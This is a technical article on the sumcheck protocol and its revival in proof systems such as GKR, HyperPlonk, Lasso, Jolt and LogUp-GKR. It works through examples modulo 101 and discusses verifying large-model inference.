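# The return of the sumcheck protocol since 2023 and its use to prove large-model inference

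## The sumcheck protocol, and why proof systems left it and came back

The sumcheck protocol lets a computer with little power check an enormous sum computed by a stronger but untrusted computer. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised it at the start of the 1990s as a tool of complexity theory, the study of which problems computers can solve and check efficiently. According to a16z crypto's *The 'useless' theory behind modern SNARKs (ft. Gödel Prize winner Noam Nisan)*, Nisan thought such ideas were far too theoretical for practical technology, and for a quarter of a century he seemed to be right. Since 2023, though, sumcheck has become the core of several leading proof systems, including HyperPlonk, Lasso, Jolt and Binius, and engineers have used it to build programs that certify which neural network produced a given output.

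When a customer pays for answers from a large language model that runs on someone else's machines, the provider could secretly substitute a smaller model. The customer has neither the model's parameters nor the hardware to rerun the computation and check. In cryptographic terms, the provider is the *prover*, which does the computation and tries to convince the customer, the *verifier*, that the result is correct. The verifier wants to check the result with a small fraction of the work needed to redo the computation. In an *interactive proof*, an idea from the 1980s, the verifier asks the prover randomly chosen questions, then accepts or rejects. With sumcheck, an honest prover always convinces the verifier, and a cheating prover does so with at most some small probability, the *soundness error*.

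### A sum, three rounds and a liar

All the arithmetic takes place in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The usual case is the integers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 is 9, because 110 leaves a remainder of 9, and half of 1 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102 leaves 1. There is no rounding, and school algebra still holds. In particular, two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, and everything below depends on this fact. Two different cubics modulo 101 therefore agree at no more than three of the 101 points, so a verifier who compares them at one random point will very probably notice the difference.

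Sumcheck deals with sums of the form

$$H=\sum_{b_1\in\{0,1\}}\cdots\sum_{b_v\in\{0,1\}} g(b_1,\dots,b_v),$$

where $g$ is a polynomial in $v$ variables and the sum runs over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. With 30 variables there are more than a billion terms. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, works through a much smaller case in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023), the textbook to which many introductions to the subject send their readers. His polynomial is

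$$g(x_1,x_2,x_3)=2x_1^3+x_1x_3+x_2x_3.$$

The eight terms add up to 12 modulo 101, and the prover announces this number. The verifier could add eight terms itself, but this example assumes that it cannot.

In the first round, the prover replaces $x_1$ with a variable $t$ and sums over the other two variables. The four terms are $2t^3$, $2t^3+t$, $2t^3$ and $2t^3+t+1$, so the prover sends $8t^3+2t+1$. The full sum must equal this polynomial's value at 0 plus its value at 1, which is $1+11=12$. To check that the polynomial itself is right, the verifier picks a random number, say 2, and asks for a proof that the polynomial's value there, 69, is correct. That value is again a sum, over $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_1$ fixed at 2, and has half as many terms. The same step then repeats.

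| Round | Polynomial from the prover | Check at 0 and 1 | Random challenge | Value still to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8t^3+2t+1$ | 1 + 11 = 12 | 2 | 69 |
| 2 | $34+t$ | 34 + 35 = 69 | 3 | 37 |
| 3 | $16+5t$ | 16 + 21 = 37 | 6 | 46 |

After the third round, every variable is fixed. The verifier computes $g(2,3,6)=16+12+18=46$, sees that it matches the claim left by that round, and accepts. Each round turned two claims (the half of the sum with the variable at 0 and the half with it at 1) into one claim at a random point.

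Suppose instead that the prover announces 13. The true first polynomial would fail the check, since its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, so the prover has to send a false one, for instance $8t^3+3t+1$, whose values there are 1 and 12. The challenge 2 now gives 71 instead of the true 69. To support 71, the prover must send another false polynomial, say $34+3t$ (34 + 37 = 71), and the challenge 3 gives 43 instead of 37. A third false polynomial, $16+11t$, also passes its check (16 + 27 = 43), and the challenge 6 gives 82. The verifier rejects only at the final evaluation, because $g(2,3,6)$ is 46.

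This liar goes undetected only if a false polynomial agrees with the true one at the random challenge. Here each pair agrees only at 0, so the liar has about a 3 per cent chance over three rounds. A liar could improve those odds by choosing a first cubic that agrees with the true one at three points. In general, the soundness error is at most the sum of the highest degrees of $g$ in each variable, divided by the size of the field. In this example that is (3 + 1 + 1)/101, just under 5 per cent. In a field of about $2^{128}$ elements, the same protocol has an error below one in $10^{37}$.

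The verifier does one short check per variable and evaluates $g$ once. The prover's work halves each round, so for low-degree polynomials the total stays within a constant factor of computing the sum itself.

### Turning tables into polynomials

Real data, such as the parameters of a neural network, comes as tables of numbers. Applying sumcheck to a table requires a polynomial that agrees with it, and the standard choice is the *multilinear extension*. With the entries numbered in binary, this is the unique polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that equals the corresponding entry at every 0/1 input. The ZKDL Camp lecture notes give the example of a table with the values 3, 4, 1 and 2 at positions 00, 01, 10 and 11, whose multilinear extension is $3-2x_1+x_2$.

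A polynomial called *eq*, for "equality", gives the recipe:

$$\mathrm{eq}(x,y)=\prod_i \big(x_iy_i+(1-x_i)(1-y_i)\big).$$

For strings of zeros and ones, the eq polynomial $\mathrm{eq}(x,y)$ equals 1 if $x$ and $y$ are the same and 0 if they differ. Multiplying each table entry $f(b)$ by $\mathrm{eq}(x,b)$ and adding the results gives the extension $\tilde f(x)=\sum_b f(b)\,\mathrm{eq}(x,b)$. The eq polynomial is used nearly everywhere in this field, including in the zerocheck, a sumcheck-based test that a polynomial is zero on every 0/1 input.

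Changing one entry of the table changes the extension at almost every point. If someone changes the last entry from 2 to 3, the polynomial gains a term $x_1x_2$, and modulo 101 the old and new versions differ at 10,000 of the 10,201 possible points. A verifier who checks one random point of the extension will therefore almost always catch the change, while sampling a few entries of a large table would usually miss it. The extension also has low degree. A table with a million entries needs only 20 variables, so the total degree is at most 20, whereas a polynomial in one variable through a million points generally has degree 999,999.

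Matrix multiplication, the operation on which neural networks spend most of their arithmetic, fits this mould very well. If $C=AB$, then for any points $r$ and $s$

$$\tilde C(r,s)=\sum_{k}\tilde A(r,k)\,\tilde B(k,s),$$

with $k$ running over all 0/1 strings. The right-hand side is exactly the kind of sum that sumcheck handles. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns in the schoolbook way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The sumcheck for the product has 12 rounds with a quadratic polynomial in each, or 36 field elements in all, after which the verifier needs one value of $\tilde A$ and one of $\tilde B$. The prover may multiply the matrices by whatever method is fastest, and the proof adds work that grows only with the number of entries.

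### GKR: one sumcheck per layer

A whole computation involves more than one sum, and in 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum found a way to check one by chaining sumchecks together. Their protocol is called GKR, after their initials. Their paper *Delegating Computation* (2017 version) describes a server that runs a computation for a client and proves the result. The server, as prover, runs in polynomial time, and the client, as verifier, needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

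GKR starts from a *circuit*, a computation arranged in layers of additions and multiplications (the "gates"), where each layer uses the results of the one before. In an example from Thaler's textbook, the inputs are 3, 2, 3 and 1. The middle layer squares the first input, squares the second, multiplies the second by the third, and squares the fourth, giving 9, 4, 6 and 1. The output layer multiplies the first two of these together and the last two together, giving 36 and 6.

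The prover sends the two outputs. The verifier forms their multilinear extension, $36-30z$, and evaluates it at a random point. At $z=2$ the value is −24, or 77 modulo 101. Whether 77 is right depends on the middle layer, and the dependence is itself a sum. For circuits in general it reads

$$\tilde W_i(z)=\sum_{b,c}\Big(\widetilde{\mathrm{add}}_i(z,b,c)\big(\tilde W_{i+1}(b)+\tilde W_{i+1}(c)\big)+\widetilde{\mathrm{mult}}_i(z,b,c)\,\tilde W_{i+1}(b)\,\tilde W_{i+1}(c)\Big).$$

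Here $\tilde W_i$ is the extension of the values in layer $i$, counting layers from the output. The wiring functions add and mult are 1 where gates $b$ and $c$ feed gate $z$ through an addition or a multiplication, respectively, and 0 elsewhere. In the example with $z=2$, the sum has two non-zero terms, −1 × 9 × 4 and 2 × 6 × 1, and they do add up to −24.

The prover and verifier run a sumcheck on this sum. At the end, the verifier needs the values of the middle layer's extension at two random points. It does not know that layer, so the prover supplies the values, and the verifier merges them into one claim, for example by taking a random weighted sum. A second sumcheck reduces this claim to evaluating the inputs' extension, $3-x_2-x_1x_2$, which the verifier can do itself because it has the inputs. A deeper circuit needs one sumcheck for each layer.

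For a circuit with $S$ gates in $d$ layers and $n$ inputs, the verifier's work grows like $n+d\log S$. This requires wiring regular enough for the verifier to evaluate add and mult quickly, as in a neural network, which repeats a few large operations many times. A direct implementation of the prover takes time up to the cube of the circuit size, but later algorithms brought this down to linear. Timofey Yaluhin of the blockchain developer ChainSafe notes in *Understanding GKR* that, for matrix multiplication, the prover takes less than ten times as long as a C++ program that only evaluates the circuit. GKR is this fast because the prover never has to cryptographically commit to the intermediate values, which is usually the most computationally demanding part of a proof system, according to LambdaClass' *GKR protocol*.

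### Commitments, hashing and secrecy

On its own, GKR requires the verifier to read the whole input, which is impractical when the input includes billions of model parameters, and worse when those parameters are a trade secret. A *polynomial commitment* removes this requirement. The prover publishes a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to a single polynomial. When the verifier later asks for the polynomial's value at some point, the prover opens the commitment by sending the value and a proof that it matches the fingerprint. A model's owner can therefore commit to the parameters once, then open the commitment whenever a sumcheck ends with the verifier needing a value of their multilinear extension.

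Sumcheck alone holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, but adding a commitment means the guarantee holds only as long as nobody can break the cryptography behind it. Cryptographers who want to mark this difference call a system with the weaker guarantee an *argument* instead of a proof.

As described so far, the protocol also requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages in real time. The *Fiat-Shamir transform* removes this requirement by replacing each of the verifier's random challenges with a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point. The prover can then produce the entire exchange alone, as a single file that anyone can check later. Sumcheck suits this transform because, as the MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) point out, its verifier sends only random field elements. If the resulting proof is short and quick to check, it is called a *SNARK*, a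 succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

Hashing makes large fields necessary because it lets a dishonest prover try variants in private until one works, whereas a live verifier allows only one attempt. Modulo 101, where each try has a nearly 5 per cent chance of success, this would take about 20 tries. Yaluhin gives the example of a field with $2^{31}-1$ elements, which is convenient for computer hardware but still far too small. Systems built on it draw their challenges from an extension field with about $2^{124}$ elements.

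A proof has *zero knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of its statement. Plain sumcheck does not have this property because every round polynomial summarizes the prover's data. To fix this, the prover masks $g$ with a random polynomial $\gamma$ of the same shape. The prover first commits to $\gamma$ and announces its sum. The verifier then picks a random multiplier $\rho$, and the two run sumcheck on $g+\rho\gamma$. At the end, the prover opens the commitment to $\gamma$ at the final point, and the verifier subtracts the contribution of $\gamma$. A SNARK with zero knowledge is called a zkSNARK.

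### The univariate years

All of these parts existed by the late 2010s, but most implementers built something else. Writing in 2020 for ZKProof, a forum for people who work on zero-knowledge proofs, Thaler called sumcheck "a bit under-appreciated" in that community and guessed at the reasons. Its proofs grow with the logarithm of the computation's size, while the competing approach offered proofs of constant size. Proof size matters a great deal to a blockchain that has to store every proof forever. Sumcheck by itself was also neither zero-knowledge nor succinct for statements about secret data. The engineer Remco Bloemen, also guessing, adds in *Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR* that the protocols were arguably more complicated, and that people ranked proof systems mainly by proof size, where a system called Groth16 led.

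The rival proof systems used polynomials in a single variable. In Plonk, a popular example, the prover encodes the values in a circuit as polynomials that take those values at $n$ fixed points. The circuit's rules hold if a certain combination of these polynomials is zero at all $n$ points, which happens exactly when the combination is divisible by the polynomial whose only roots are those points. The prover computes the quotient and commits to it, and the verifier tests the division at one random point. The protocol needs few rounds, and with the right commitment scheme the proof is a handful of numbers.

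The prover has to compute the quotient using Fourier transforms, which are fast algorithms for switching between a polynomial's coefficients and its values. Their running time grows like $n\log n$, and they need a great deal of memory. a16z crypto's *Approaching the 'lookup singularity'* cites a deployed system of that generation, Polygon's zkEVM, that needed more than 250 gigabytes of memory to prove a single batch of blockchain transactions.

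The commitments are worse. Plonk's prover commits to about seven random field elements per gate, by a16z crypto's count, on top of the values of the computation. These extra elements depend on the verifier's challenges, so they are large, typically around 256 bits, even if the circuit handles only zeros and ones. With commitments based on elliptic curves, larger values take longer to commit to, because each value acts as an exponent. A full exponentiation can be some 400 times slower than one multiplication in the same group. Batching speeds this up by a factor of ten or more. Small values allow another tenfold speedup, but the random elements are too large to benefit from it.

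### The return

Sumcheck replaces most of that expensive cryptography with field arithmetic. One field operation is orders of magnitude faster than committing to one arbitrary field element. A Plonk-style prover with a million gates commits to about seven million large random numbers, whereas a sumcheck over a million terms takes 20 rounds, and in each the prover sends a few field elements in the clear. The prover must still commit to the secret inputs and, in many designs, to some intermediate values, but these can be few and small. With multilinear polynomials, it can also work directly on tables of values, without a Fourier transform. Two systems from 2019 showed that combining sumcheck with commitments worked. Libra, by Tiancheng Xie and colleagues, gave GKR a linear-time prover and zero knowledge. Spartan, by Srinath Setty of Microsoft Research, removed GKR's layers. Its prover commits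 to the values of the computation once and uses sumcheck to show that they obey all the rules. Part of Spartan later became the technical core of Lasso and Jolt, which prove the execution of programs by looking up results in tables.

It is harder to say why the wider move came only some years later. Bloemen attributes it to *recursion* becoming practical. A prover can use a second SNARK, one with tiny proofs, to prove that it has checked the long sumcheck proof, and then publish only the tiny proof. Proof size is then no longer a reason to reject a faster prover. Provers also badly needed to be faster. In a16z crypto's *A technical FAQ on Lasso, Jolt, and recent advancements in SNARK design*, Thaler recalls that he had optimistically estimated a million-fold overhead compared with running the program.

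Much of the case for sumcheck comes from Thaler, who argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* (2025) that fast SNARKs use the protocol to minimise the prover's two main kinds of work, committing to data and proving the data well-formed. He is not a neutral judge, because he is a research partner at a16z crypto, the crypto arm of a venture capital firm, and its engineers build Jolt. Competitors' choices are better evidence. StarkWare, which made its name with univariate proofs, uses GKR for the lookups in its prover Stwo, and Yaluhin sees a broad consensus that GKR matters again.

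Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) report in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* that Jolt's prover now spends 65 to 70 per cent of its time on the sumchecks themselves for programs of around a billion processor cycles. The sumchecks take this long because they use a large field. A non-interactive proof needs a field of at least 128 bits to be sound, Jolt's elliptic-curve commitments raise this to 256, and multiplying two 256-bit field elements takes 40 to 100 processor cycles. Recent designs, Binius above all, therefore try to keep the data in very small fields and use large field elements only for the challenges.

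## HyperPlonk: circuit proofs without Fourier transforms

*HyperPlonk* (Chen, Bünz and colleagues, 2022) keeps Plonk's format for describing computations but eliminates the Fourier transforms by rebuilding Plonk's checks out of sumchecks. It still does its arithmetic in a large field. The paper appeared at the Eurocrypt conference in 2023.

### Plonk's table

In the format of Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019), in *PLONK*, a computation is a table with one row per gate. A row holds a left input $a$, a right input $b$ and an output $c$, which must satisfy

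$$q_La+q_Rb+q_Mab+q_Oc+q_C=0.$$

The $q$'s, called *selectors*, are constants that depend on the circuit, not the data. With $q_L=q_R=1$, $q_O=-1$ and the others at 0, the row is an addition. With $q_M=1$, $q_O=-1$ and the others at 0, it is a multiplication. Selectors can also express other rules. For example, if both inputs are the same number $x$, then $q_M=1$, $q_L=-1$ and the others at 0 give $x^2-x=0$, which forces $x$ to be 0 or 1.

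The following circuit takes 3 and 4 and computes 91 in four rows.

| Row | Gate | Left | Right | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | add | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 01 | multiply | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | multiply | 7 | 12 | 84 |
| 11 | add | 84 | 7 | 91 |

The gate equation applies to each row separately. A cheating prover could write 8 × 12 = 96 in row 10 and satisfy the equation, even though the 8 should be the 7 from row 00. Plonk therefore also needs a wiring check, which shows that all cells on the same wire hold the same value.

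Plonk's prover encodes the columns as polynomials in one variable and computes the quotient described above. The polynomial it divides is large because the wiring check multiplies four polynomials of degree about $n$, where $n$ is the number of rows, giving a product of degree about $4n$. Multiplying these coefficient by coefficient would take on the order of $n^2$ steps, so the prover instead uses fast Fourier transforms to evaluate each polynomial at $4n$ points, multiplies the values point by point, and transforms back. Gabizon and colleagues count eight transforms of size $4n$, five of size $2n$ and twelve of size $n$ in one proof. For a million gates, that is over a billion field multiplications, and in their tests the transforms took about as long as the elliptic-curve work.

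### Zerocheck

HyperPlonk indexes the same table by 0/1 inputs. Some of the bits give the row number in binary, and two more give the column (00 for left, 01 for right, 10 for output). The prover commits to a single multilinear polynomial $M$ whose values on these inputs are the table's entries. For the four-row circuit, $M$ has four variables and therefore 16 values on 0/1 inputs, 12 of which are used.

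Write $L(x)$, $R(x)$ and $O(x)$ for the three columns, and let the selector $s(x)$ be 1 on addition rows and 0 on multiplication rows. All the gates are correct if

$$f(x)=s(x)\big(L(x)+R(x)\big)+\big(1-s(x)\big)L(x)R(x)-O(x)$$

is zero on every row. Running sumcheck on $f$ itself would not establish this, because errors can cancel. Suppose the prover claims that 3 × 4 = 13, carries the 13 forward correctly, and then claims that 7 × 13 = 90. The first error makes $f$ equal to −1 on its row, the second makes it +1, and the sum is still 0. The wiring is consistent too. The circuit now outputs 97.

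The remedy is to give each row a random weight that the prover learns only after committing. The verifier picks a random point $r$, and the prover has to show that

$$\sum_{b}f(b)\,\mathrm{eq}(r,b)=0.$$

As a function of $r$, the left-hand side is the multilinear extension of the table of errors. It is the zero polynomial if every error is zero. Otherwise, it is a non-zero polynomial of total degree at most $v$, the number of variables, and vanishes on at most a fraction $v/|\mathbb F|$ of all points, where $|\mathbb F|$ is the size of the field. If there is an error, a random $r$ therefore almost always gives a non-zero value. The prover and verifier then run an ordinary sumcheck with a claimed total of 0. This method is called the zerocheck, and Chen and colleagues credit the idea to Spartan.

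With $r=(5,8)$, the false table fares as follows.

| Row | Claim | Error | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 | 28 | 0 |
| 01 | 3 × 4 = 13 | −1 | −32 | 32 |
| 10 | 7 × 13 = 90 | 1 | −35 | −35 |
| 11 | 90 + 7 = 97 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The products add up to −3, or 98 modulo 101. For this pair of errors the weighted sum is always $r_1-r_2$, so the errors go undetected at this step only if the verifier draws two equal numbers, which has probability 1/101. Otherwise the prover must convince the verifier that a nonzero sum is 0. Because the polynomial $f\cdot\mathrm{eq}$ has degree four in each of two variables, the prover succeeds with probability at most 8/101. HyperPlonk's real field has 255-bit elements, which makes these probabilities negligible.

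An honest prover starts from the correct table and the claim 0. With the challenges 2 and 4, its two round polynomials reduce that claim to 27 and then to 100. The verifier opens the commitments at the point (2, 4), gets 21, 81 and 96 for the three columns and 11 for the selector, and uses these values to compute $f=75$. It computes $\mathrm{eq}(r,(2,4))=35$ itself. Since 75 × 35 is 100 modulo 101, which matches the final claim, the verifier accepts.

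The verifier computes the one value of $f$ it needs from openings of polynomials that the prover had to commit to anyway, so the prover never commits to $f$ itself. There is also no quotient, so the prover doesn't need the Fourier transforms of size $4n$. The paper therefore claims a linear-time prover, whose work grows like $n$ instead of $n\log n$.

### The wiring check

A permutation $\sigma$ of the cells describes the wires. In the example, the value 7 occupies three cells (the output of row 00, the left input of row 10 and the right input of row 11), and $\sigma$ moves each of these cells to the next in a cycle. The wiring is right if $M(x)=M(\sigma(x))$ for every cell. Plonk and HyperPlonk both test this with a method of Bayer and Groth. The verifier picks random numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and the prover shows that

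$$\prod_x\big(M(x)+\beta[x]+\gamma\big)=\prod_x\big(M(x)+\beta[\sigma(x)]+\gamma\big),$$

where $[x]$ is the number of cell $x$. Take just two cells, numbered 1 and 2, on one wire. If both hold 7, the two sides contain the same two factors in a different order. If they hold 7 and 8, the sides differ by exactly $\beta$, whatever $\gamma$ is.

To prove a long product, Plonk keeps a running total from each row to the next. This requires a simple rule for finding the next row, but HyperPlonk labels rows with 0/1 strings, and no linear rule gives the next string. HyperPlonk instead uses a technique from Quarks, multiplying the factors in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one number remains. One polynomial with an extra variable stores this whole tree. A second zerocheck proves that each entry above the bottom level equals the product of the two below it, by showing that the difference is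 zero everywhere.

The prover does have to commit to the tree, whose entries take as much work to commit to as the extra elements in Plonk. The error is also larger than the zerocheck's, because it grows with the number of cells rather than the number of variables. With four million cells, the error is negligible in a 255-bit field, but in a field of about $2^{31}$ elements a cheating prover would have a roughly one in 500 chance of success. The full version of the paper, last revised in December 2023, adds a different permutation check for small fields.

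### Why complicated gates became cheap

Plonk lets designers define their own gates. Raising a number to the fifth power takes three multiplication rows ($x^2$, $x^4$, $x^5$) but only one row of a custom gate. Adding two points on an elliptic curve takes two rows with suitable gates and ten or more without them. The saving is limited because a gate of degree $d$ gives Plonk polynomials of degree about $dn$, and both the Fourier transforms and the commitments grow accordingly.

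In HyperPlonk, raising a gate's degree lengthens only the sumcheck's round polynomials. The prover does more field arithmetic, evaluating the gate at a few more points for each pair of rows, but the committed tables stay the same size. For $n$ rows and a gate of degree $d$, Chen and colleagues estimate that the number of group exponentiations, the slow elliptic-curve steps, falls from about $dn$ to about $n+d\log n$. With a million rows and degree 32, that is a little over one million instead of 34 million. In his doctoral thesis, *Improving the Privacy, Scalability, and Ecological Impact of Blockchains*, Bünz (2023) reports an experiment in which raising the degree from 2 to 32 increased proving time by only 30 per cent. As Chen and colleagues argue, support for high-degree gates matters more than avoiding the Fourier transform, because better gates shrink the whole table.

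### The timings of 2023

Bünz ran the prototype on a rented Amazon server with 64 AMD cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. The baselines were Jellyfish, an optimised Plonk library from Espresso Systems, and a version of Spartan adapted to the same elliptic curve. The times below are in seconds.

| Prover | 2¹⁰ rows, 64 threads | 2¹⁴ rows, 64 threads | 2²⁰ rows, 64 threads | 2²⁰ rows, 1 thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
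| HyperPlonk, simple gates | 0.07 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 103 |
| HyperPlonk, degree-5 gate | 0.10 | 0.4 | 13.5 | 185 |
| Jellyfish Plonk | 0.07 | 0.46 | 22 | 284 |
| Spartan | 0.51 | 1.9 | 44 | 223 |

With 64 threads, HyperPlonk using Jellyfish's own degree-5 gate overtakes Jellyfish at about 16,000 rows and is 1.6 times as fast at a million. On a single thread it is already about 1.5 times as fast at a thousand rows, and the ratio hardly changes up to a million, so the advantage does not look much like the difference between $n$ and $n\log n$. The ratio grows with the number of rows only when 64 threads are used, probably because Fourier transforms are harder to split among processors.

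The gaps are bigger for whole applications. Chen and colleagues report that HyperPlonk takes 38.2 seconds to prove a batch of 50 private blockchain transactions, compared with 110 seconds for Jellyfish and 39 minutes for Spartan. Most of the sixtyfold lead over Spartan comes from the table format, because Spartan's simpler constraints need $2^{25}$ rows for the job and Plonk's need $2^{20}$. For a small hash computation of 144 rows, HyperPlonk was slower than Jellyfish, taking 88 milliseconds compared with 40.

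All of these numbers come from the designers, three of whom worked at Espresso, the company behind the Plonk baseline. The designers timed mock circuits of the right size, not the applications themselves. The row counts assume lookup tables, which the prototype did not support, though Bünz expected the slowdown from adding them to be minor. The timings are a useful record of how a sumcheck prover compared with a good Plonk prover in 2023, but they are a poor guide to the speed of current systems.

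### Longer proofs, and the choice of commitment

Plonk's proofs are about 400 bytes whatever the size of the circuit. HyperPlonk's are more than ten times as large, at 4.7 kilobytes for $2^{20}$ rows and 5.5 for $2^{25}$, because the prover has to send data in every sumcheck round. They are still much smaller than the proofs of two earlier systems with linear-time provers, Gemini and Kopis, whose reported sizes for $2^{20}$ rows were 18 and 39 kilobytes. Checking a HyperPlonk proof for $2^{20}$ rows took less than 20 milliseconds on a laptop.

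These sizes depend on the commitment scheme, which for HyperPlonk must support multilinear polynomials. The prototype used a multilinear version of KZG, the elliptic-curve scheme common in Plonk systems. It needs a one-time setup ceremony, which is secure if at least one participant is honest and works for any circuit up to a maximum size. A hash-based scheme avoids the ceremony, but for $2^{25}$ entries the opening proof alone grows from 0.8 to about 250 kilobytes. With Orion, a scheme with a very fast prover, it is 5.5 megabytes. Chen and colleagues cut Orion's proofs to about 7 kilobytes by using a second SNARK to prove most of the verifier's checks, but this requires the ceremony again.

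### What builders took up

Much of the later work on HyperPlonk itself is about making it faster. *HyperPianist* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) spreads the proving over many machines. *Need for zkSpeed* (Daftardar, Bünz and colleagues, 2025) presents a chip design for the whole protocol and reports an average speedup of 801 times over a conventional processor.

In their profile of a million-gate proof, commitments and their openings account for about 94 per cent of the multiplications in the twelve functions listed. On a laptop, however, Bünz had measured only 37 per cent of the running time in that kind of work and 61 per cent in operations on the tables, including the sumchecks. Memory probably explains much of the difference. The sumcheck rounds perform less than a quarter of a multiplication per byte of data and the commitments perform about eight, so a processor running sumcheck spends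 much of its time waiting for data. A second chip design, *zkPHIRE* (2025), supports gates of high degree and runs the gate zerocheck at the same time as the wiring commitments to save time.

The zerocheck is also used outside HyperPlonk, in the company Succinct's SP1. SP1 is a *zkVM*, a proof system for the execution of ordinary programs compiled to a processor's instruction set. Version 6, called Hypercube, switched entirely from univariate to multilinear polynomials because, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube*, multilinear tables can be packed together without wasting space on padding. According to Succinct's *Zerocheck*, the verifier combines all the processor's constraints with a random multiplier, and a single zerocheck then covers every row. The same sumcheck also handles claims left over from a GKR proof elsewhere in the system. Succinct's *Introduction* refers readers to Thaler's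 textbook, not HyperPlonk, for background on the zerocheck, so any influence on SP1 may have come from the older sumcheck literature that both drew on.

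## Lasso and Jolt: proving programs by table lookups

HyperPlonk builds its gates from additions and multiplications in a finite field. Ordinary programs also compare numbers, shift them and combine their bits, and these operations are awkward to express in field arithmetic. Order has no algebraic meaning in a finite field. Modulo 101, for example, 100 and −1 are the same number. To prove the bitwise AND of two 8-bit numbers, which has a 1 wherever both numbers have a 1, the prover has to commit to all 16 bits. The circuit then checks that each bit is 0 or 1 and that the bits recombine into the two numbers, and multiplies each pair of corresponding bits.

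A *lookup argument* avoids this work. It proves that every value in a list occurs in a fixed table. If the table holds every triple of the form ($x$, $y$, $x$ AND $y$), the prover only has to show that its triple is one of the rows. Setty, Thaler and Wahby, in *Unlocking the Lookup Singularity with Lasso*, give the example of checking that a number is below $2^{128}$. Checking this bit by bit takes at least 129 constraints and 128 extra committed values per number. With a table of all the allowed numbers, it takes one lookup. Provers for language models later used lookups for softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

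The obstacle is that the table can be too large to write down. An AND table for pairs of 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ rows. In several earlier lookup arguments, the prover's running time did not grow in proportion to the table, but they needed a one-time setup as long as the table. The largest existing setups covered fewer than $2^{30}$ entries.

### Lasso: one huge table from a few small ones

Lasso, the lookup argument of Setty and colleagues, avoids building the huge table by splitting each lookup into lookups in small tables and combining the results with a simple formula. An AND table for 8-bit numbers has 65,536 rows, but a 4-bit AND table with 256 rows is enough to compute 182 AND 93.

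| | Upper four bits | Lower four bits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1011 (11) | 0110 (6) | 182 |
| Second number | 0101 (5) | 1101 (13) | 93 |
| AND | 0001 (1) | 0100 (4) | 16 × 1 + 4 = 20 |

Comparison splits in a similar way. One number is smaller than another if its upper half is smaller, or if the upper halves are equal and its lower half is smaller. This takes one small table for "less than" and another for "equal".

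For a long list of ANDs, let $a$ be the list of claimed results, and let $H(i)$ and $L(i)$ be the entries that the prover read from the small table for the two halves of lookup $i$. The verifier picks a random point $r$, and the prover uses sumcheck to show that

$$\tilde a(r)=\sum_i \mathrm{eq}(r,i)\,\big(16\,H(i)+L(i)\big).$$

This sum has one term per lookup, however many rows the huge table would have had.

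The prover must also show that it read the small table honestly. Lasso does this with *offline memory checking*. Each cell of the table starts with a record containing its entry and the count 0. Each read removes the cell's record and writes a new one with the count raised by 1. At the end, the verifier checks that the records written, including the initial ones, match those removed by reads plus those still in the table. Suppose two lookups use the cell for 6 AND 13, which holds 4. The records written are (4, 0), (4, 1) and (4, 2). The two reads removed the first two, and the third remains. If the prover claims to have read a 5, it removes a record (5, 0) that was never written, and no later read can fix the mismatch. To compare the two collections, the prover multiplies together randomised versions of the records in each, much as in HyperPlonk's wiring check.

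Nobody has to commit to the small table, because the verifier can evaluate its multilinear extension on its own. For 4-bit AND, the extension is $x_1y_1+2x_2y_2+4x_3y_3+8x_4y_4$, where $x_1$ and $y_1$ are the lowest bits.

With $m$ lookups in a table of $N$ entries and each lookup split into $c$ pieces, Lasso's prover commits to about $3cm+cN^{1/c}$ numbers. The first term counts an address, an entry and a count for each read, and the second counts the final counts. For a million 64-bit ANDs in eight pieces, the small tables have 65,536 entries each and the total is about 24.5 million numbers. Committing to the operands' bits instead would take 128 million. Lasso's numbers are also all small, so committing to them avoids the slow elliptic-curve arithmetic that Plonk's large random values require.

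### LogUp-GKR: lookups as sums of fractions

A second kind of lookup argument replaces the slips with fractions. If $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the looked-up values, $t_1,\dots,t_N$ are the table entries and $m_j$ is the number of times that $t_j$ occurs among the lookups, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{X-a_i}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{m_j}{X-t_j}.$$

For the lookups 7, 3, 7 in the table 3, 5, 7, the multiplicities are 1, 0 and 2. At $X=10$, the left side is 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/3 and the right side is 1/7 + 0/5 + 2/3, and both equal 17/21. A false lookup, say of 6, would add a term $1/(X-6)$ to the left, and no choice of multiplicities on the right can reproduce it for every $X$. The prover has to commit to the multiplicities before the verifier picks a random $X$, because a prover that knew $X$ could solve for a multiplicity that made the two sides agree there. In arithmetic modulo the prime $p$, the number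 of lookups must also stay below $p$, because $p$ copies of the same false fraction add up to zero.

GKR is well suited to proving these sums. The circuit adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, using the school rule

$$\frac{p_1}{q_1}+\frac{p_2}{q_2}=\frac{p_1q_2+p_2q_1}{q_1q_2}.$$

It keeps the numerators and denominators separate to avoid division. In the example, with a 0/1 filling the empty place, the left side's four fractions become 10/21 and 1/3, then 51/63. The right side becomes 5/35 and 2/3, then 85/105. The verifier checks that 51 × 105 equals 85 × 63 and that neither denominator is zero. One sumcheck per layer then reduces the claims about these outputs to claims about the fractions at the bottom. There the verifier needs one value from each of the extensions of the lookups, the table and the multiplicities.

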